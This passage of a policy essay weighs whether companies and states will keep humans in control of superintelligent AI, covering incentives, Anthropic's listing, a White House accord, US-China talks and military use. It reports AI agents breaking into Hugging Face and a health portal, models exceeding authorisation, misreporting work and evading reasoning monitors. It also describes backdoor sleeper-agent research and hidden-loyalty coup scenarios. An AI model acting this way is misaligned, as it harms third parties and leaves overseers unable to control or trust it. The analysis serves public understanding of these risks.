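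Ball told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that some people who expect a handover think it would be good, but others don't. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, denied and disavowed the view. They may disagree partly because some of those involved are talking about what researchers expect and others about what researchers want. A rival could mistake someone who thinks a handover is likely and hopes to make it less dangerous for someone who supports it.

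### Agreeing on control but not on capability

Nearly all the leaders in this dispute endorse human control, but most of them run or work for companies trying to build systems more capable than people. The two positions are compatible if people can control machines more capable than they are. Someone who wants human control is committed to a limit on capability only if they also believe people couldn't control a machine beyond that limit. Aguirre believes people couldn't control any superhuman general AI, while most of the executives seem to believe this only about machines far more capable than people.

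OpenAI came closest to connecting the two questions. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They warned that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if its developers align it perfectly. Under the proposal, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on the same day as Wang's.

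This is a concession to the case for human primacy, since it accepts that a machine's good intentions are not enough. But it doesn't endorse primacy, because people would be in charge of machines more capable than themselves, as a board is in charge of a gifted chief executive. Altman and Brockman describe "how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence" as a question for society, which assumes that superintelligence will exceed it by some amount. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post from the same day in which Altman likewise asked how much smarter than people society is comfortable with AI becoming.

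The proposed measure is also of little use for measuring the gap between machines and people. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A probability of one in two gives a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. But Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time. Perplexity might therefore help developers compare their models with one another, but a limit "relative to people" would have to come mainly from the other evaluations.

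Microsoft, by contrast, is drafting a code that would forbid AI systems from resisting shutdown, pursuing unauthorized objectives, behaving differently when they detect a test, or avoiding oversight. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that enforceable rules matter more than trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive. A machine that surpassed humans at everything could obey every rule in the code, so a person could support all of it without wanting humans to remain the most capable actors.

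Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control with the help of AI. As Zvi describes the plan, people would use AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from endangering the world. Humans might then be in charge without being the most capable actors. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path and people will quickly lose control. Success would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

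Zvi reaches a harsher conclusion, that every plan for superintelligence he has seen amounts to a handover, involves something worse, or would soon fall apart. The only exception he knows of is not building it. If he is right, anyone who opposes a handover should also oppose superintelligence, and the executives' apparent agreement would commit them to stopping. His argument rests partly on his not having found a stable alternative, which doesn't prove that none exists, and he says it would be good for someone to produce a better plan. The executives haven't done so, and several have described the difficulty themselves.

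Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its leaders' views than posts on X. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Because both companies accepted delays, their concern is probably more than publicity. But they are still building more capable machines, if more carefully, and neither has promised to stop short of human ability.

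Their plans are similar. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that each new version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next. Altman and Pachocki have written that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that deciding what is worth doing should remain a key role for people. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in the same post they expect AI, working with human researchers, to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Under this plan, people would still choose the goals, but AI would supply much of the capability. The managers in Ball's company began with a similar division of work.

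An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gave a reason to doubt that shared opinions will make much difference. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover to machines in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations were those that bet on the future of machines, and they ended up devoting more of themselves to that future whatever their original goals. Even if all researchers preferred human primacy, they could still work for companies that grow by eroding it.

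Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control of its future, and they invited every leading developer to make the same commitment. Amodei, Wang and Suleyman could probably do so without changing their plans, because the commitment requires a company to stop only if building superintelligence would mean losing control, and for now each company judges that for itself.

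## Where developers' interests differ from the public's

A company that judges for itself whether a new system is safe enough will weigh its own gains and losses. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. For example, a factory may save money by dumping waste in a river, which harms the people downstream. AI developers may do something similar with risk, because their owners keep the profits from a more capable system while everyone shares the harm if people lose control of it.

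### Shares of the gain and the harm

Suppose a new system would earn its developer $30 billion but adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The developer is worth $2 trillion, and its owners can't lose more than that. (These numbers are invented.) The owners' expected loss is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so they go ahead for the $30 billion, even though the world's expected loss is $1 trillion.

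The developer may still be right to go ahead, because outsiders also get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations and that consumers received most of the rest. If that were true here, the system would be worth about $1.5 trillion to everyone together, and the public should want it too. The developer would receive 2% of the gain and bear 2% of the harm, so its interests would match the public's. They diverge when its share of the gain exceeds its share of the harm.

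There are two reasons to expect developers' interests to differ from the public's. First, some of a developer's income comes from customers it takes from rivals that would have sold them something nearly as good. If the system in the example added only $300 billion to the world's wealth, the owners would still earn their $30 billion and go ahead, even though the public would expect to lose. Second, the developer's share of the harm shrinks as the disaster gets worse. Extinction would kill executives too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but their own lives and those of people they love are a tiny share of the eight billion at stake.

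Developers' gains are already enormous. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The annual figure is more reliable because US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the part-year ones. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trades briefly took it above $2 trillion. The seven co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own shares in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*,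 for about $1.96 billion before fees. OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but names no source.

Insurers charge more for riskier work, so insurance usually makes companies pay for some of the danger they create. But Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims could also sue. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. However, a court can't collect more than a company owns, or anything after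 human extinction.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus describes harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering the harms to everyone else and whether the people who check AI's work have the time and authority to overrule it. This would tell the public more about those harms but wouldn't make Anthropic pay for them.

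Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty might make some investors value the shares less. But investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, so they probably didn't expect the duty to cost them much.

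### When restraint was expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of AI capability. It included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

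People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replying to the post wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

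Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer should stay at the frontier. It says that if it stopped, less careful companies would lead AI development, and it would lose both its influence over regulation and the advanced models it needs for safety research. The argument has some merit, since a company with no customers and no recent models would have little influence over how others behave. But in Gan's model of three companies, a company that slowed down alone still lowered the chance of catastrophe, though by much less than a common rule would.

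The argument is also too convenient. Any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and it justifies continuing as long as any rival does. A developer that made the argument sincerely could say in advance what would change its mind, such as a level of danger at which its influence would no longer justify adding to the race.

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 followed actual incidents. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in September and, Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting the models off from the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

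These are serious safety problems, but they are also product defects. A business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of its work. OpenAI's commercial interest therefore partly matched the public's, and the company also had reason to fear lawsuits and regulation after the break-in. By contrast, Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to stop while rivals took its customers, because of a danger that might never occur and would mostly have fallen on outsiders. The two cases suggest that companies hold back more readily when a fault has already embarrassed them or would annoy their customers.

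OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which said the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI thus released a model that was worse than its previous public one on a problem very similar to its second reason for shelving GPT-6.1. It did strengthen its safeguards before the release, and it published the results.

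Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and not to bend to business pressure. That promise is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

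Anthropic can certainly afford a pause of several months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion from the share sale. Together these would cover the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year three times over, and the company could keep selling its existing models during the pause. But its commitments total about $895 billion, or 13 years' revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, and it can't meet them unless it keeps growing.

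### What employees stand to lose

Engineers have little say in their company's plans, but they often own some of its shares. Suppose an engineer holds 100,000 Anthropic shares, worth about $11 million at the opening price. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. She could sell about $1.1 million worth that day. If a long pause in training then cut the share price by a fifth, she would lose about $2 million on her remaining shares.

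Shares can also discourage staff from criticising their employer. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. The public listing may make dissent easier, since staff who have sold shares can afford to resign and speak freely.

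Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before the listing. NDTV reported that his shares had not yet vested, so he didn't yet own them outright. A warning that costs the speaker a fortune is better evidence of sincerity than one that costs nothing, although the speaker can still be wrong about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, stayed at Anthropic. Employees can therefore dissent without leaving, but even a researcher who thinks AI could well kill everyone may keep helping to build it.

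If enough employees objected at once, a company would have to listen. Zvi notes that Anthropic has only about 5,300 staff and brings in more than $6.6 million of revenue a year per employee. But staff don't always use their leverage for caution. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. His dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many of them surely thought the board had behaved badly, so we can't tell how much the money mattered. Employees' leverage also may not last, because threats to leave will carry less weight once AI can do most of their work. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that Anthropic told investors in November it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

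### Which humans stay in charge

Soldiers and officials have also stopped coups by refusing to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power without their cooperation.

In the most overt case, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement can look like an ordinary way to save money, but by the time he gives an unlawful order, no one is left who would refuse it.

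Another way is to give AI systems a hidden loyalty. Someone with access to a model's training could make it serve them secretly while passing every test. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems that a government later bought for its army. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that part of this is possible. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and in some cases taught the models to hide it better. But a simple trigger is much easier to create than a loyalty that guides an AI through a long and complicated plot.

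The third is exclusive access. A company's leaders could keep its best models for themselves and use them as a vast staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers that nobody else could match. If those models also sped up the company's research, a lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability before outsiders noticed.

None of these would end human primacy as defined here, because an actor's tools count towards its capability. A human dictator with an obedient army of machines would be the most capable actor in his country, while everyone else could lose all their influence. Like the handful of people Kokotajlo fears, the dictator would have no reason to object unless he doubted that the machines would obey him. He has good reason to doubt it. One reply to *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter would have to rely on AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people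 to keep it in check, so an AI with aims of its own could take power instead.

Restricting advanced AI to a few trusted firms could make a coup easier. Having fewer developers reduces the pressure to race and gives inspectors fewer sites to watch, but it also gives each developer's leaders access to AI that almost nobody else has. A critic of Ball in the Harvard Salient asks who will gain knowledge and power once the government has restricted both to a select few. The same question applies to Anthropic. Its co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes. An independent trust elects four of the seven directors, but Zvi reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. This protects the company from shareholders who want it to go faster, but it also leaves a great deal to the judgement of the seven co-founders.

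Davidson and colleagues favour sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups rather than giving many people access to the best models. Courts, legislators and rival companies could each have AI good enough to detect and resist a plot, without everyone getting a model that can design a virus. Wide access could also prevent anyone from having a decisive advantage, but it would help people who want to make biological weapons or attack hospitals' computers.

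Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties if they have enough access. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. The researchers planted this objective for a test, and a real conspirator might hide a loyalty better than they did.

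Public oversight could deal with open loyalty and exclusive access, for example by requiring companies to tell legislators what their internal models can do and who may give them orders. As with the instructions given to police machines, oversight protects nobody if all the overseers answer to the person planning the coup.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of checks it asks for:

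1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

These are sensible measures. They apply during training as well as after release, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. A chief executive would also find it harder to withhold information from a board committee that hears directly from an auditor. But a company that ignores its auditor faces no legal penalty, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding". The accord doesn't make companies pay for the risks they impose on others, and none of its four layers limits who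 may use a company's most powerful models or for what purpose.

The auditors may not be very independent either. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

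The same arrangement could work for AI, although AI is harder to measure than smoke. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its measures into law, and Ball has supported requiring the largest companies to admit outside evaluators and undergo audits. Congress could have a public body assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on the companies, and delay a release when they find a serious fault. That body would need protection from both the companies and the White House, because a president who controlled it could delay everyone else's models while his government used the best ones.

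## Where states' interests differ

A president who kept the best AI models for his government could use them against other countries as well as his opponents at home. Premise 3 applies to governments too, and implies that each does better if humans remain the most capable actors. How plausible this is for a particular country depends on its position in the AI race.

### Leaders, rivals and everyone else

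The United States is ahead in AI, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Human primacy suits a leading state partly because it is already strong. If nobody built superintelligence, the US would still have the largest economy and the most powerful armed forces, and would never have to find out whether it could control such a machine. But it would give up the hope of turning a short lead into a permanent one, and China would have time to catch up.

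A close rival has more to gain from human primacy than the leader does. The two worst outcomes for China are humans losing control of a superintelligence and the US building one that it can control. Human primacy rules out both. In return, China would give up its chance to overtake the US, and a limit fixed today might keep it in second place for good. It therefore has a reason to call for restraint while it tries to catch up.

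Most countries have no company that could build superintelligence. They share the danger but cannot win the race, so in the payoff model they are always in the position of the developer that holds back alone. The danger has already reached one of them. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. These countries would give up no chance of winning by keeping humans in the lead, although they might wait longer for new medicines and cheaper services. Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for the states with the least influence over the race. Taiwan is an exception because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and earns a great deal from the race. A close American ally might be another, since it might prefer an American victory to a draw.

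### The Manhattan Trap

The leading state's case for racing to build superintelligence depends on the winner gaining a lasting advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that anyone who believes in such an advantage should be afraid to pursue it. They take two assumptions from Americans who want a national project to build superintelligence and work out what else would follow, without themselves claiming that it would be so powerful.

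The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden jump in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the losing side could still threaten to retaliate. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

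A Chinese government that fits these assumptions would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional missiles, was less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have no reason to race against it. The US might keep its project secret, but its construction, electricity use and supply chain would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security against spies could protect the American lead by stopping China from stealing the models, but China would then have more reason to attack.

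Even if the US avoids a war, a machine that could defeat any army could also defeat the US army, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing to China. The sudden jump in capability would also leave researchers little time to work out new methods of control.

Winning the AI race against China would still be dangerous for Americans. The company, official or agency directing the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. A race meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end it in the United States, particularly if the project was hurried and secret.

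This is a strong argument against people who make both assumptions, but others can ignore it. A government may expect AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces gradually, as electricity did. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general lead in technology differs from racing to superintelligence, and they thought in 2024 that American policy was mostly aimed at a general lead. The third danger also falls on citizens more than on their rulers. A president who expected to direct a superintelligence himself might see the power it gave him over other Americans as a benefit.

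One of the paper's examples shows why a government might race to build superintelligence even if it fears losing control. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the US considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision.

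How much trust such an agreement needs depends on how attractive it is to win. The paper illustrates this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, since the printed numbers contradict its text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% sure. The two states can manage with imperfect inspections if both see victory as nearly worthless, but advocates of racing deny that victory is worth so little.

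### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on the danger of attack. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the Meta executive who warned against a handover in November 2026. The three doubt that states would keep a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They also expect some officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

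Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of sabotage could deter states from trying to build superintelligence, because a government has little reason to start a project it expects rivals to wreck. A state whose rival was about to gain control of a superintelligence, or to lose control of one, would have good reason to sabotage the project first. Its spies would first find out what the rival was building. Then hackers or bribed insiders could tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

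Attacking a large data centre seems easier than defending one. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

One objection to deterrence is that violations would be hard to detect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence requires clear limits that each side can monitor, and the ability and will to punish violations. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside it. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence agency would have to assess a hostile project with far less help, possibly within days.

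Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without an attack, so sabotage can look like an ordinary fault. But engineers who blame a fault will fix it and try again. Sabotage can delay a project undetected, but it can deter the engineers only if they realise that somebody did it and could do it again.

States would also have to agree on what deserves punishment. This is difficult because AI improves gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. If a company's AI doubled the speed of its research, some states might call that a bid for monopoly, while others might set the threshold at five or ten times the speed. Each government would want to draw the line just beyond its own best project. If the line were vague, a state might cross it by accident or attack a rival that had not crossed it. Hendrycks and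 colleagues suggest inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors could examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules, but both sides would first have to trust the inspectors.

The most obvious worry is that sabotage would lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage, and to build data centres far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* replies that this works only if both sides believe the threats, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. It also accepts that a race without deterrence could lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

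History gives limited support to the idea that great powers sabotage one another's most important projects. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The US considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. When the US had a nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union spied on its laboratories and built its own bomb. Defenders of MAIM can answer, correctly, that one atomic bomb didn't threaten to end every other state's independence, but then the theory depends on governments recognising a threat they have never seen before.

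MAIM would also do more to protect the balance between states than to protect human primacy. Two powers could satisfy it by building superintelligence at the same speed. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time and make inspections attractive.

### Trump, Xi and the dialogue

When a reporter asked Donald Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams (2026). He had already compared the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project in a November 2025 executive order. On 19 November 2026 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He called AI "almost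 completely good", but said people had to manage its bad elements carefully.

The same day, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had made a similar appeal at the White House in September. In July, he had told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

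This is the opposite of what happens in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where the stronger of two unequal states pauses first. One explanation is that Trump thinks the danger is small and the potential gain large. Another is that Xi gives up little by saying what he did. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would call for cooperation, but so would one that only wanted the US to slow down. If China accepted a limit on its own developers, that would be better evidence of its motives, but none of these statements offers one.

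The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements that followed Xi's visit to Washington in September. The American announcement described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese one was almost identical but used the term AI instead. Trump calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean that the two sides are discussing machines more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

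Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By 17 November, with talks due that month, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

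The incident channel serves a shared interest. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese power grid, China might mistake an accident for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents.

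A hotline also doesn't slow a race. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and their combined nuclear arsenal roughly doubled over the next 23 years. The US tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

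### States that can't win

The new chip controls also affected countries outside the contest. They required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in foreign data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies with headquarters in the US were exempt. American rules could therefore limit these countries' access to AI without protecting them from what American companies built.

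Xi has tried to appeal to such countries by offering open-source AI and help for poorer states, and has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A government with no AI industry may care more about getting access to AI than about keeping humans the most capable actors. The two aims can also conflict, since giving everyone capable models makes it harder to enforce a limit on what anyone builds.

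The United Nations gives these states a vote but little power over the leaders. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but excluded military uses from both. António Guterres, then secretary-general, had separately called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that work without human control. In December 2024, 166 states voted to continue talks on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against.

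States without a weapon have sometimes shaped the rules for it. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began campaigning at the UN in 1958 to stop their spread, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed ten years later. The treaty succeeded partly because it let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. In 2017, states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty banning them, and no nuclear power has joined it. If AI follows the same pattern, countries that can't win the race to build advanced AI may get an agreement that keeps newcomers out, but not one that stops the US and China.

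### Human control in war

Governments' promises of human control are hardest to keep in war, where waiting for a person to decide can mean losing. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, and AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover every target an AI selected. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy the second version by approving an invasion and leaving everything afterwards to machines. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mentions security risks and human control but not the military.

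Being "involved" may also mean very little. If an AI proposes 1,200 targets in an hour and one officer must approve each of them, he has three seconds per target. Twenty officers could spend a minute on each target, but the army would have to find and train them, and an enemy that skipped the review could strike first. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that its analysts checked targets independently. An officer who approves nearly everything resembles the military commander Aguirre describes.

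Under their existing policies, the United States and China could each support human control while building most of the weapons they wanted. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not say that a person must approve each strike. In 2018 China proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that covered only those that nobody could switch off once they had started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition, even if it chose all its own targets.

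Sometimes even a cautious government has no time for a human decision. If a missile flying at 900 metres a second comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 28 seconds to respond. Since the 1980s, navies have used guns that can fire at such missiles automatically. A captain can turn the system on in advance and turn it off again, but if the captain had to approve each shot, the ship could be sunk. Neither the US nor China is likely to accept such a requirement, and people on both sides would be less safe if they did.

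The phrase "human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. Trump said in September that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", as defined by the Communist Party. Both positions are compatible with human control, but they put the government in charge and give ordinary people no say. Both are also compatible with ending human primacy, since a ruler might hope to command machines far more capable than people.

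The interests of the United States and China are most closely aligned on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, and both governments published the agreement. Each country benefits if the other has someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Keeping a human in its own decision also puts each side at little disadvantage, because some of its submarines would survive a first strike and its president could still order retaliation an hour later. Drones, by contrast, may be lost while their commander waits for permission to act.

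That shared interest depends on the submarines staying hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean," in which a state could find its enemies' submarines, among the breakthroughs that advanced AI might bring. A government that thought it could lose its whole nuclear force in minutes would have a strong reason to let a machine decide when to fire.

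## Where users and people alive today may want faster progress

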